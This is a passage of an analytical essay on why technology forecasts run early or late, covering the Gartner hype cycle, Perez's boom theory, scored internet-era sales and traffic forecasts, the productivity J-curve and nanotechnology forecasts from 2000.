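Gartner's line rises steeply, falls and then rises again more gently. A reader of Gerard's site noticed that it roughly follows the higher of Fosdick's two curves, which is publicity until they cross and usability afterwards. Fosdick had drawn rising usability only for technologies that succeed, but Gartner put every technology on a line that leads to success. Gerard objects that most new technologies go nowhere. He adds that people tend to invoke the model during the slump, when they have no evidence that their technology will recover.

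Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies will "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. They did not claim that every technology recovers, and they listed several ways one can fail, but the chart alone does not show this.

### From trigger to plateau

The first of the model's five phases is the Technology Trigger, when a breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts wide interest. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist at this stage, as with miniature fuel cells in 2003.

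Publicity then climbs to the Peak of Inflated Expectations. Journalists speculate about the technology's effect on business and society. The first products are expensive and hard to use. In 2002 a Bluetooth headset cost $200, although Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside eventually to cost about $5. Start-ups multiply and use the excitement in their marketing, and some early investors look for a chance to sell. A few adventurous companies run trials, but most look into the technology without buying it, so there is almost no adoption at the peak.

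In the Trough of Disillusionment, trials fail in public, journalists lose interest, and many suppliers merge or close. Fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted the technology. The surviving suppliers keep improving their products, and some early customers find a use for them. Linden and Fenn match this phase to the marketing writer Geoffrey Moore's "chasm", the gap between a few early adopters and the majority of companies.

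On the Slope of Enlightenment, companies learn from experience what the technology is good for, and suppliers release second and third versions that need less tailoring. The model ends at the start of mainstream use with the Plateau of Productivity, which begins when about 30% of the target audience has adopted the technology or is adopting it.

We can apply these markers to the S-curve example from the first section, which has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint in year 12. Adoption passes 5% at about year 6 and 30% shortly after year 10. By then, the forecaster who expected 4 percentage points a year would expect 41%, which is still too high. Adoption overtakes the forecast only shortly before year 12, so in this example the hype cycle covers the overestimate in Amara's law and ends before the underestimate begins.

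### Three speeds

Linden and Fenn sorted technologies by how long they take to get through the cycle.

| Speed | Time taken | Typical signs | Examples given in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track | 2 to 4 years | High value, easy to use, runs on existing infrastructure | Instant messaging, text messaging |
| Normal | 5 to 8 years | Few obstacles | None |
| Long-fuse | 10 to 20 years | Needs basic science, new infrastructure, regulation or scarce skills | Email, the internet, nanotechnology |

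The signs are sensible, and a forecaster could check several in advance. A fuel cell needs a distribution network and a smart card needs a reader, so neither was likely to spread within three years. Another warning sign was science-fiction fascination that ran far ahead of what a technology could do, with artificial intelligence as one example.

The speeds are less useful as forecasts because choosing the wrong one can produce a large error. If analysts call a technology normal and it turns out to be long-fuse, it will take between 1.25 times (10 years against 8) and 4 times (20 years against 5) as long as they forecast. Linden and Fenn also concede that the quickest fast-track technologies are hard to detect in advance. Fast-track technologies skip the peak and the trough, so they are exceptions to the curve.

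### Phoenixes, ghosts and extinctions

The 2003 paper describes several kinds of technology that depart from the curve. "Phoenix" technologies repeatedly go through enthusiasm and disillusionment. Linden and Fenn named artificial intelligence, intelligent agents, collaboration software and biometrics, and thought such technologies usually moved very slowly because of basic problems of method. "Ghost" technologies work, but too few people want them, so they stay in the trough until they become obsolete or come back inside other products. "Extinct" technologies lose to a competitor before they reach the plateau, as analogue high-definition television lost to digital. The paper's examples of technologies that survive only in a niche include expert systems and virtual reality.

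These categories allow for failure, but an analyst can't use them to predict it. Linden and Fenn's 2003 list of ghosts included internet terminals (cheap devices for getting online without a computer), interactive television, power-line networking and video on demand. Internet terminals and video on demand were on the list for the same reason, but streaming services later made video on demand an ordinary way to watch television, while internet terminals did not return in the form people had expected.

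The niche category also makes the 30% marker easier to reach. Suppose 30 firms use a system that its makers intended for 1,000. Adoption is 3%, which puts the system in or near the trough. If the makers decide that it suits only 100 firms, the same 30 users are 30% of the target audience and the system has reached the plateau. Linden and Fenn accept that a target audience may shrink as a technology evolves, so anyone using the marker to test a forecast has to keep the original audience.

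### How analysts place a technology

Gartner's analysts discuss a technology's hype and maturity, then agree on where it belongs on the hype cycle. Linden and Fenn give no formula for this. Early on, when little else is known, the analysts rely more on hype. They rely on it less once they have information about performance and adoption.

The vertical axis of the hype cycle reflects talk about a technology at first and use of it later. The 2003 chart labels the axis "visibility", but Linden and Fenn explain that "vacuous hype", mostly from the media, drives the first part of the curve, while better performance and growing adoption drive the second. Adoption may keep growing while the technology's reputation falls into the trough. Fosdick's graph showed publicity and adoption separately, and publicity keeps falling after the technology succeeds. This agrees with Linden and Fenn's remark that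 hype typically disappears once thousands of companies depend on a product.

The height of a point is also relative to each technology's own scale, so mesh networks (in which wireless devices relay each other's signals) could be at their peak with less total publicity than a better-known technology in its trough. The same technology can also have two positions at once. In 2003 Gartner placed speech recognition on the slope in call centres and in the trough on desktop computers. Separating applications makes sense, but it lets someone who says only that speech recognition has recovered, or has not, find support on one of the charts.

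### What the model adds to Amara's law

The hype cycle adds events that an observer can look for, such as first products, bad press, supplier failures and second versions. It also gives a rough duration of two to twenty years. The main advice Linden and Fenn drew from it was that companies should not buy a technology because it is fashionable or ignore it because it has disappointed. They recommended other tools for ranking technologies against each other.

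The model has no rule for distinguishing a technology in the trough from one that has failed for good. Suppliers fail and journalists stop writing in both cases. A technology that stays in the trough for fifteen years could be long-fuse, a ghost or finished, and the 2003 paper gives no date after which an analyst should give up on it. According to Gerard, Gartner's 2018 guide had a label for innovations that would be "obsolete before plateau". An analyst who applies this label in advance is making a forecast that someone can check, but it has to be based on knowledge of the technology, not on the curve. Fosdick's question about whether any company has made the product work is more useful here.

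Researchers later began to collect data on how often technologies follow the curve. Linden and Fenn's reason for expecting this pattern was that people stay the same while technologies change. This doesn't explain why people would err towards optimism, and other researchers have given more specific reasons.

### Promises that become obligations

In the sociology of expectations, sociologists of science study how technologists use promises. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) starts from the problem that a new technology needs money before anyone can show that it is useful. At that stage, investors and officials have little to judge it by except expectations.

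In his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises turn into requirements. He traced this process in a research project at the chemicals company Akzo, in the growth of membrane technology, and in the worldwide race to build high-definition television. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the steps. Researchers offer a vague picture of what may be possible. Funders accept it and set up a protected space, such as a programme with its own budget. The picture then becomes a list of functions that the researchers must deliver. The results lead to new promises, and the cycle repeats. The gap between the promise and the work may narrow with each round, but it doesn't always.

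This explains why promises that reach the public tend to be bold. A modest promise is less likely to win a protected space, and once a programme depends on a bold promise, its staff have reason to keep defending it. Writing about biotechnology in *Hope Against Hype*, Brown (2003) found that early hopes are rarely in proportion to later results.

Vague promises can also cause delays. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* covers two uses of nanotechnology, large-area electronics and drug delivery. Open-ended promises influenced policymakers, but companies hesitated to invest and waited for one another because nobody had specified what customers would eventually want. A forecast in such a field may be too early partly because of the promises that made it popular. A promise can also bring an event forward if it attracts enough money.

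The sociologists' version of the cycle doesn't have to end in success. Borup and Konrad write that expectations may grow again after a collapse, in the same form or a different one, and that one area can go through several collapses. For example, *The role of overpromising in system change* compares enthusiasm for a hydrogen economy in the 1970s with a second wave around 2000, and treats both as periods of overpromising. An observer in the late 1990s could have mistaken the renewed interest for the Slope of Enlightenment.

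These researchers were also less sure than Gartner that the pattern was general. Two weeks after Linden and Fenn's paper appeared, van Lente, Brown, Konrad, the science-policy scholar Arie Rip and others met in Utrecht. The programme in Expectations Network's *Utrecht 2003* (2003) included a session titled "Hype-disappointment cycles as a general phenomenon?"

### Speculation that pays for infrastructure

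The economist Carlota Perez gives a different explanation in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), where she argues that booms are part of how whole economies absorb a major technology. She told strategy+business that there had been five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century, each lasting 45 to 60 years.

In *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, Perez (2012) divides each revolution into two halves, installation and deployment, each lasting two or three decades. During installation, financiers lead. They back new firms, force old ones to change, and eventually speculate, until a crash ends the boom. During deployment, producers lead, and the new methods spread through the rest of the economy. In Britain, canal mania ended in the panic of 1793, and strong growth followed in the early nineteenth century. Railway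 mania ended in a panic that she dates to 1848, and the Victorian boom began two years later.

Speculation is wasteful for investors, but it leaves behind infrastructure. A canal still carries goods after its first shareholders have lost their money. In a passage quoted by the technology newsletter Stratechery, Perez calls financial frenzy a powerful force in spreading a revolution, "in particular its infrastructure". In Lebdioui's *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (2025), she says that relatively unfettered finance is indispensable for finding out what a new technology can do. On this account, boom forecasts can be right about how widely people will eventually use a technology even if they are wrong about when investors will profit.

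Recovery isn't automatic in Perez's theory either. She argues that governments have to regulate finance and guide investment before the golden age can begin, and that how long this takes depends on how well they do it. By her dates, the wait lasted four years after 1793, two after 1848, and as many as fourteen in the United States after 1929. The latest wait is harder to fit into this pattern. *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009) treats the internet crash and the 2008 financial crisis as two stages of one event, equivalent to 1929. Her 2012 paper dates the turning point from 2007, yet in the 2025 interview, 18 years later, she still described the golden age as something that could lie ahead. This wait is longer than any earlier one on her list.

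Perez can explain the delay by saying that governments have not acted, but this makes the theory hard to refute, because any golden age supports it and the lack of one can be blamed on policy. Her evidence also comes from five revolutions already known to have succeeded, so it reveals little about booms in technologies that never became important. EH.Net's review of *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* notes that she was well aware that the study needed supplementary research.

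According to Perez, a technology that belongs to one of the great revolutions will probably be widely used after a crash if governments act. The sociologists give no reason to expect this, since a promise can attract money and collapse whether or not the technology is any good. During a slump, a forecaster could choose between the two accounts only by already knowing whether the technology was more like railways or the hydrogen economy.

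### Who makes the forecasts

Booms can also produce early forecasts because of who gets to speak. Fosdick, himself an industry analyst, described the incentives. Trade groups paid him well to talk about the latest trends, but a talk on DB2, which thousands of companies were using, paid too little to be worth giving. Journalists needed striking headlines. Suppliers had to use the current buzzwords or risk losing sales, and programmers tended to overrate whatever they were working on. Many analysts owned shares in the companies they discussed, or took consulting fees from them, and rarely told the audience. When Fosdick organised a conference, he found that the speakers who came for free were usually selling something.

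Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, call firms whose main product is expectations "promissory organizations", and Gartner fits the description. It earns money by telling clients which technologies are overhyped, so it gains from a steady supply of hyped technologies, though poor warnings could damage its reputation.

Selection can make published forecasts too early even if everybody is honest. Suppose 100 engineers privately estimate how long a technology will take, with estimates spread evenly between 5 and 25 years. The middle estimate is 15 years, which turns out to be right. The ten most optimistic engineers, who expect it in 5 to 7 years, are the most likely to start companies, and reporters interview founders. The middle estimate in the newspapers is then 6 years, a delay ratio of 2.5. A boom strengthens this effect because investors give the optimists more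 money and journalists give them more space.

The early AI forecasts are consistent with this. Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1960 was bolder than most answers to the 1972 survey, though opinion may have cooled in between. The gap suggests that a survey is a better guide to a field's expectations than the forecasts its best-known members give to the press. Even a survey will lean somewhat towards optimism, because people who expect a technology to fail are less likely to make a career in it.

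## Internet forecasts of the 1990s and what followed

Forecasts from the internet boom are easier to check than those from the earlier AI booms. In the late 1990s research firms such as Forrester and Jupiter Communications published forecasts that gave a dollar amount and a year, and the US Census Bureau began to track online retail sales in the last quarter of 1999. The Nasdaq share index, which included many internet companies, peaked in March 2000, so we can compare forecasts that the same firms made before, during and after the peak.

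### Online shopping

Early forecasts of online spending were too low. In 1997 Forrester expected Americans to spend $7.2 billion online in 2000, and Jupiter expected $15.6 billion. *Online sales on the rise* (Richtmyer, 2000) reports that by August 2000 Forrester estimated that year's total at $38.8 billion and Jupiter at $28 billion. For 2003, Forrester then expected $143.8 billion and Jupiter $86.3 billion.

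These forecasts are hard to score because Forrester and the U.S. Census Bureau counted different things. Travel was Forrester's largest category in 1998, but the official figures leave out online travel services and ticket agencies because, according to the Census Bureau's *About the Surveys*, they are not retailers. Comparing dollar levels therefore makes Forrester's forecasts look less accurate than they were.

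It is fairer to compare growth than levels. Forrester's August 2000 forecast implied that sales would multiply by 3.7 in three years. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales* gives $27.2 billion for 2000, and sales first reached 3.7 times that, about $101 billion, in 2006. The growth took six years instead of three, a delay ratio of 2.0. Compared by level, the ratio is 3.3, because the Census figure did not pass the forecast $143.8 billion until 2010.

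The table applies both methods to ten forecasts. The official series starts too late for the 1997 forecasts, so the ratios for those forecasts use Forrester's own estimates for 1998 and 1999.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast of US online retail sales | Year sales reached that level | Delay ratio by level | Delay ratio by growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 1997 | $7.2bn in 2000 | 1998 | 0.3 | n/a |
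| Jupiter, 1997 | $15.6bn in 2000 | 1999 | 0.7 | n/a |
| Forrester, late 1998 | $108bn in 2003 | 2006 | 1.6 | n/a |
| Forrester, 1999 | $184bn in 2004 | 2011 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Jupiter, August 2000 | $86.3bn in 2003 | 2005 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Forrester, August 2000 | $143.8bn in 2003 | 2010 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Forrester, later in 2000 | $269bn in 2005 | 2014 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Forrester, 2003 | $229.9bn in 2008 | 2013 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
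| Forrester, 2005 | $329bn in 2010 | 2015 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Forrester, 2015 | $480bn in 2019 | 2018 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The four forecasts from 1999 and 2000 have a median growth ratio of 2.0. The three that Forrester made from 2003 onwards looked just as far ahead but have a median of 1.0. The sample is small, and Forrester made three of the four earlier forecasts within about a year, so they are hardly independent. But the difference suggests that the boom roughly doubled the ratio, and that forecasts improved quickly after it ended.

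Forrester's successive forecasts of online sales in 2003 show the effect of the boom more directly. In late 1998 the firm expected $108 billion, according to Internet News' *Travel, Online Retail Will Be a $108 Billion Business by 2003*. In August 2000 it expected $143.8 billion. Later that year, Forrester's *The Web And Web-Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales* raised the figure to $154 billion for purchases made on personal computers alone. In 2003, Forrester put the total at $95.7 billion, so its forecasts had been too high by 13%, then 50%, then 61%. Forecasts normally improve as the date gets closer, but these got worse, unless the firm had widened its definition.

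In 1997 the forecasters had badly underestimated how fast online shopping would grow, so they understandably extended the new rate. Christopher Kelley of Forrester told Richtmyer that nobody in 1997 would have believed in $500 computers and free internet access. Jupiter's Vipul Patel was more cautious, because he thought internet companies had bought some of the growth with heavy marketing and might not keep spending that way. Jupiter's forecast had the lowest ratio of the four.

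Forrester was better at predicting how many people would shop online than how much they would spend. In 1998 it expected more than 40 million American households to shop online by 2003. Its 2003 release implies that about 38 million did. But Forrester's *Online Retail To Reach $184 Billion By 2004* forecast that each household's spending would triple in five years, partly because people would start buying groceries online. A year earlier the firm had warned that groceries lacked a feasible distribution model. In 2003 online food and drink sales came to $3.7 billion.

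Forrester's forecasts of online market share are hard to score because they used a much smaller retail total than the U.S. Census Bureau does. Forrester expected online sales to reach 6% of retail spending by 2003 and, in its 2003 release, 10% by 2008. According to the Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*, online sales passed 6% in late 2013 and reached 10% in early 2019, which would give delay ratios of 3.0 and 3.2. But Forrester's forecast of $108 billion in online sales for 2003 implies total retail sales of $1.8 trillion, while the Census Bureau counted almost $3.3 trillion that year. The ratios therefore mostly reflect the difference in definitions.

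### Trade between businesses

Forecasts of trade between companies were larger and harder to check. Since before the web, companies had been sending each other orders through electronic data interchange (EDI), a set of standard message formats used mostly over private networks. The Census Bureau counts EDI as e-commerce, but Forrester counted only trade in which the customer placed the final order over the internet.

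Redmond Channel Partner's *Forrester* (1998) reported that Forrester expected business-to-business trade over the internet to reach $1.3 trillion in the United States by 2003. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2003 Highlights* gives $1.57 trillion for business-to-business e-commerce that year, but this total includes orders sent by electronic data interchange (EDI), which did not always use the internet. EDI accounted for 86% of e-commerce sales by merchant wholesalers, excluding manufacturers' sales branches. If the same share held for all business-to-business e-commerce, about $220 billion went through other channels, a sixth of the forecast. Internet orders probably totalled more than that, because some EDI messages travelled over the internet.

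The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) made a forecast that can be tested against official data, because it also counted private networks. According to Cox (1999), in *Online B-to-B Market Growing at 33 Percent a Year*, BCG put American business-to-business e-commerce at $671 billion in 1998 and expected $2.8 trillion in 2003. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2007* gives $2.76 trillion for 2006 and $3.08 trillion for 2007. Counting from 1999, the forecast allowed four years and the trade took eight, so the delay ratio is 2.0. BCG also expected e-commerce to make up 24% of all trade between businesses, which it did by 2006, a ratio of 1.8. The Census estimate covers only manufacturers and wholesalers, while BCG included government and other sectors, so BCG's measure would probably have reached the forecast sooner.

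The total eventually reached the $2.8 trillion BCG had forecast, but not in the form BCG had described. BCG expected the internet to carry $2.0 trillion of it and private networks to grow little, yet in 2007 EDI still made up 73.5% of merchant wholesalers' online sales. The dependence on EDI was already visible in 1999. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, 52% of the factories that took online orders that year used the internet more than any other channel, but those factories accounted for only 5% of the value of manufacturers' e-commerce shipments. Large factories had kept their existing systems while small ones adopted the internet.

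Other forecasts were bolder. In 2000, Jupiter estimated that the online share of business-to-business trade would rise from 3% to 42% in five years, according to the Dallas Fed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2005* implies a share of 22% in 2005, even with electronic data interchange (EDI) included. Gartner, the firm behind the hype cycle, forecast $8.5 trillion of worldwide internet trade between businesses for 2005, according to Pinsent Masons' *B2B e-commerce to reach $8.5 trillion in 2005*. U.S. business-to-business e-commerce totaled $2.2 trillion that year, including trade over private networks.

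Part of the problem was that forecasters relied on what companies said they planned to do. Forrester's *eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004* drew on interviews with 80 executives at large companies, and more than 90% of firms said they planned to buy and sell on the internet. It concluded that online marketplaces, where many buyers and sellers meet, would handle 53% of online business trade by 2004. But executives could state such plans without committing to anything, and a firm could carry out its plan by trading online with one supplier while using electronic data interchange (EDI) with the rest.

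Expectations also rose quickly. In mid-1997 Forrester forecast $327 billion by 2002, and 18 months later it forecast four times as much for 2003. *Growth of Electronic Commerce* (1999) compared a dozen estimates and adopted one of the highest, but still expected only $1 trillion by 2003 to 2005, counting sales worldwide to both consumers and companies. It called these figures "very speculative".

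### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

Telecommunications companies made a more expensive mistake about how fast internet traffic was growing. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated an estimate from UUNET, one of the largest operators of the internet's long-distance links, that traffic doubled every 100 days. *Growth in the "New Economy"* traces the figure to a 1997 white paper from the search company Inktomi. A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission later wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999.

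In October 1998, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T Labs, estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* that traffic was growing by about 100% a year, or doubling annually. The popular claim that traffic doubled every 100 days, which would mean growth of about 1,150% a year, had been roughly right in 1995 and 1996. *Growth in the "New Economy"* reports a study that found growth of about 1,000% a year in that period. Growth then fell to 100% in 1997 and 1998, but people kept repeating the earlier figure.

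Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows almost 2,000-fold in three years, compared with eightfold if it doubles every year. A company that laid fibre for the faster rate would have built about 250 times the capacity it needed after three years. The delay ratio is 3.65, since each doubling took 365 days instead of 100.

In a later chapter, *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko write that the belief in faster growth increased investment in telecommunications, and that the crash came when investors realised that capacity in place and under construction far exceeded demand. They thought supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling. The spare fibre fits Perez's account of crashes that leave useful infrastructure behind.

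This episode differs from the retail forecasts because the evidence against the claim was already public. Coffman and Odlyzko published their estimate about 17 months before the Nasdaq peaked, so an investor could have avoided this mistake by checking a current figure, without predicting anything. Traffic growth has slowed a great deal since then. *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025) measured traffic at the exchanges where networks connect, and found that it grew 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024.

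### Profit forecasts

Stock analysts were also too optimistic in these years. In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019), Bordalo, Gennaioli, La Porta and Shleifer sorted American shares by analysts' forecasts of profit growth over roughly the next three to five years. In the year after sorting, the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts returned about 3% on average, and the tenth with the lowest returned about 15%. The companies with the highest forecasts tended to grow faster than others, but by much less than analysts expected.

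The same economists applied the idea to the whole market in *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (2024). Expected profit growth for large American companies rose unusually high around 2000, and both profits and share returns then disappointed. More generally, they found that high expectations for long-term growth tended to come before low returns.

A forecast that gets the growth rate wrong also gets the timing wrong. Suppose analysts expect a company's profits to grow by 20% a year for five years, which would multiply them by about 2.5. If profits grow by 10% a year instead, they take 9.6 years to reach that level, a delay ratio of 1.9. The retail and business-trade forecasts were off by about the same factor.

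Their explanation is that people exaggerate real information. Fast-growing companies are more likely than others to become giants. Suppose 1% of all companies become giants, but 5% of those with a run of strong growth do. Analysts who have just seen such a run might put the chance at 15%. They are right to raise their estimate, but they raise it too far. Forrester's forecasts fit this description, because online sales had grown faster than the firm expected between 1997 and 2000.

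"Long-term" in these studies means up to five years, which is probably the short run in Amara's law. The studies support the first half of the law, but they don't measure what companies earned twenty years later.

### Forecasts that were too low

Some people expected too little even during the boom. In a February 1995 *Newsweek* column, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been using computer networks for two decades, mocked the idea of online newspapers, online shopping and networked government. He complained that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople, and said that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month.

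Stoll described the internet of his time correctly, and his predictions held for a while. Online sales were 0.6% of American retail at the end of 1999 and did not reach 2% until 2004. He gave no dates, so a delay ratio cannot be calculated for his column. He was wrong to treat problems such as payment as permanent, because companies had a strong incentive to solve them.

In a 1998 article for the magazine *Red Herring*, the economist Paul Krugman predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically because most people had nothing to say to each other. He wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's.

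In 1998 Paul Krugman predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically and that by about 2005 its effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. He was wrong about growth, since traffic was still doubling about once a year after the crash. The economic prediction is harder to judge than its reputation suggests. In 2005 online sales were about 2.5% of retail, and most electronic trade between businesses still ran on electronic data interchange (EDI), which predated the web. Someone who looked only at those figures could have defended Krugman at the time. By early 2026 online sales were 16.9% of retail, and the comparison was no longer defensible. His main mistake was to think that seven years would be enough to settle the matter.

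Forrester overestimated spending over five years but underestimated how many American households would shop online. In a 1999 release, it expected the number to level off at around 50 million. Four years later, it forecast 63 million by 2008, with nearly 5 million joining every year.

### The long run seen from the peak

None of the dollar forecasts from 1999 and 2000 reached more than five years ahead, so we can't use them to directly test the claim that people underestimate the long run. But we can extend Forrester's forecast from later in 2000, which was that sales would grow sixfold in five years, from $44.8 billion to $269 billion.

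If that forecast is extended as a straight line, sales rise each year by an amount equal to the 2000 total. Census sales were below this line at first, passed it in 2019, and by 2025 had reached 46 times their 2000 level, compared with 26 times on the line. This closely matches Amara's law. But analysts usually think in annual rates, and sixfold growth in five years is 43% a year. At that rate, sales in 2025 would have been about 7,800 times their 2000 level, which makes the forecast too high in the short run and much further off in the long run.

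Saffo explained the law by saying that people expect change to follow a straight line when it actually follows a curve. Forecasters in 1999 and 2000 expected a curve, but a steeper one than what followed. The law's claim that people underestimate long-run effects therefore doesn't hold for the numbers analysts published at the peak, unless we assume the analysts would have switched to a straight line after the fifth year.

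It doesn't clearly hold for the forecasts made just after the crash either. Forrester's 2003 forecast was accurate on growth, and its 2005 forecast was slightly too high, perhaps because a recession intervened. Its next forecast that was too low came in 2015, when online shopping was long established, and was reported in APMdigest's *US Online Retail Sales to Top $480 Billion by 2019, Says Forrester*. So the dated forecasts that were too low came from before the boom had fully taken hold or from long after it.

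The law is a better fit for forecasts of how people would use the internet. Forrester predicted that in 2005 interactive television would play a supporting role in online shopping and mobile devices would make "rare cameo appearances". The prediction was reasonable for 2005, but it shows how little anyone knew about the form online business would take. People at the peak of the boom also overestimated the money involved.

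### Dynamos and computers

Economists had already studied why technologies take so long to affect the economy. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had once looked just as disappointing.

Power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. By 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took about two more decades for them to supply half. The large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first stations opened.

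David argued that owners had to redesign their factories to gain much from electric motors. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners first replaced the engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else, which saved little. The larger savings came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then remove the shafts, arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories and switch off idle machines. But an owner with a sound old factory had little reason to pull it down, so the change had to wait until owners built new factories.

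The comparison with factory electrification suggests that firms in 2000 were putting existing business on the web without reorganising it, much as early electrified factories replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old layout. It doesn't show how long reorganisation will take for another technology, because software is easier to replace than a factory. Electrification also succeeded, whereas many expensive machines gave disappointing early results and never produced productivity gains like those of the 1920s.

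### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a different source of delay, one in the statistics, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They argue that a major new technology requires investments that national accounts mostly miss, such as redesigned processes, retrained staff and new business methods.

A firm with 100 workers who each make one unit a year might assign ten of them to reorganise its work around the internet. Output and measured productivity would both fall by 10%, because statisticians count the ten workers' pay but not the value of what they are building. If all 100 later returned to production and made 115 units, measured productivity would rise by 28% from its low point, although the firm's real improvement on its starting position would be at most 15%. Statisticians therefore understate productivity growth while firms are investing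 and overstate it while they collect the returns. A plot of the error over time dips and then rises, like a J.

"The Productivity J-Curve", by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, adjusts the American productivity figures for unmeasured investment connected with computer hardware and software. After the adjustment, productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) was 15.9% higher than the official level at the end of 2017.

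This can explain why the internet's effect on official productivity statistics came late, but not the delays in the table above, which concern spending. The Census Bureau counts online purchases as soon as they happen. The estimate also uses share prices to value unrecorded investments, which is risky during a boom, when those prices may be too high for other reasons.

The J-curve has the same weakness as the hype cycle's trough. A firm that is reorganising successfully and one that is wasting its money both have higher costs and no extra output, and an observer can't tell them apart until the returns arrive or fail to arrive.

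### Friction and accumulation

Greenstein's explanation, that frictions inside organisations slow adoption, accounts for the delays that the J-curve leaves out. In his account, early forecasters were rarely naive about the technology but misjudged the organisations that had to adopt it.

Greenstein's account of digital music shows how much work it can take to overcome one of these frictions. He describes how standards bodies defined AAC, a successor to the MP3 format, while other organisations gathered the patents into pools, set standard licence terms and collected the royalties. Apple could then build the iPod and its iTunes shop on a format with predictable costs. Piracy continued, but people who wanted to buy music legally now had a convenient way to do it. AAC had technical advantages too, but someone forecasting from those alone would have missed the licensing work.

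The part of his argument about accumulation explains why forecasters couldn't describe the long run. New infrastructure such as broadband and 4G phone networks made further businesses possible, and he argues that the knowledge needed to predict the result did not exist in any one place. For example, Forrester knew in 1998 that online groceries lacked a distribution system, but no analyst could have known when somebody would build a profitable one.

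Greenstein's explanation, unlike David's comparison and the J-curve, gives a forecaster something to check, namely whether anyone would profit from removing each friction. Companies could profit from making online payment work, so Stoll should have expected them to do it. Large manufacturers had working EDI systems and little to gain from replacing them, so BCG had less reason to expect the internet to take over their orders by 2003.

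## Nanotechnology forecasts from 2000

Nanotechnology is the control of matter at dimensions of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Nobody publishes an official series for it like the Census Bureau's quarterly count of online sales, which made it possible to score the online shopping forecasts. The best-known forecasts of nanotechnology's value therefore depend on market researchers, who had to decide what to count.

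### A trillion dollars by 2015

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, in January 2000. The subtitle of the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) was "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution". By 2015 the programme had spent about $20.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015).

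The most quoted forecast was that in 10 to 15 years, nanotechnology would affect about $1 trillion of products a year. It came from a 2001 report edited by the sociologist William Bainbridge and Mihail Roco, the National Science Foundation official who had proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Roco (2001) repeated the forecast in *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*. Roco (2007) explained in *National Nanotechnology Initiative* that the figure was based on what experts in industry and universities had told the initiative's planners between 1997 and 1999.

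Roco also forecast 2 million nanotechnology workers, a number he got by dividing $1 trillion by $500,000 of output per worker. A 2007 white paper from the consultancy Cientifica misstated the foundation's forecast as over 200 million workers.

The years after the announcement fit the definition of a boom. According to MIT Technology Review (2005), spending on nanotechnology research almost doubled in 2004 to more than $10 billion, and corporate and private funding grew by 160%. Use of nanotechnology lagged far behind. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) cites an estimate by the market research firm Lux Research that sales based on new nanotechnologies were less than $13 billion in 2004.

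Lux then issued forecasts larger than the foundation's. In October 2004 it predicted $2.6 trillion of product revenue in 2014, or 15% of the world's manufacturing output. By July 2008 it expected $3.1 trillion in 2015, according to Semiconductor Digest. Lux Research's *Economy Blunts Nanotech's Growth* (2009) cut the 2015 figure to $2.5 trillion because of the recession.

### Drexler, Smalley and two meanings of the word

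Many people had first heard of nanotechnology as molecular manufacturing, in which machines the size of large molecules would build products by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. Schummer (2004), in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology*, traces the field's first visionary ideas to a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed this method. Such machines might also copy themselves, which led to the fear of "grey goo", a mass of replicators consuming everything around them.

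Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, thought such machines were impossible. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that a machine placing atoms one by one would need more "fingers" than the space around a reaction could hold, and that its fingers would stick to the atoms they carried. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build precise molecules with their own machinery. In a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that the cell's machinery works in water and can't make most of the materials Drexler had in mind.

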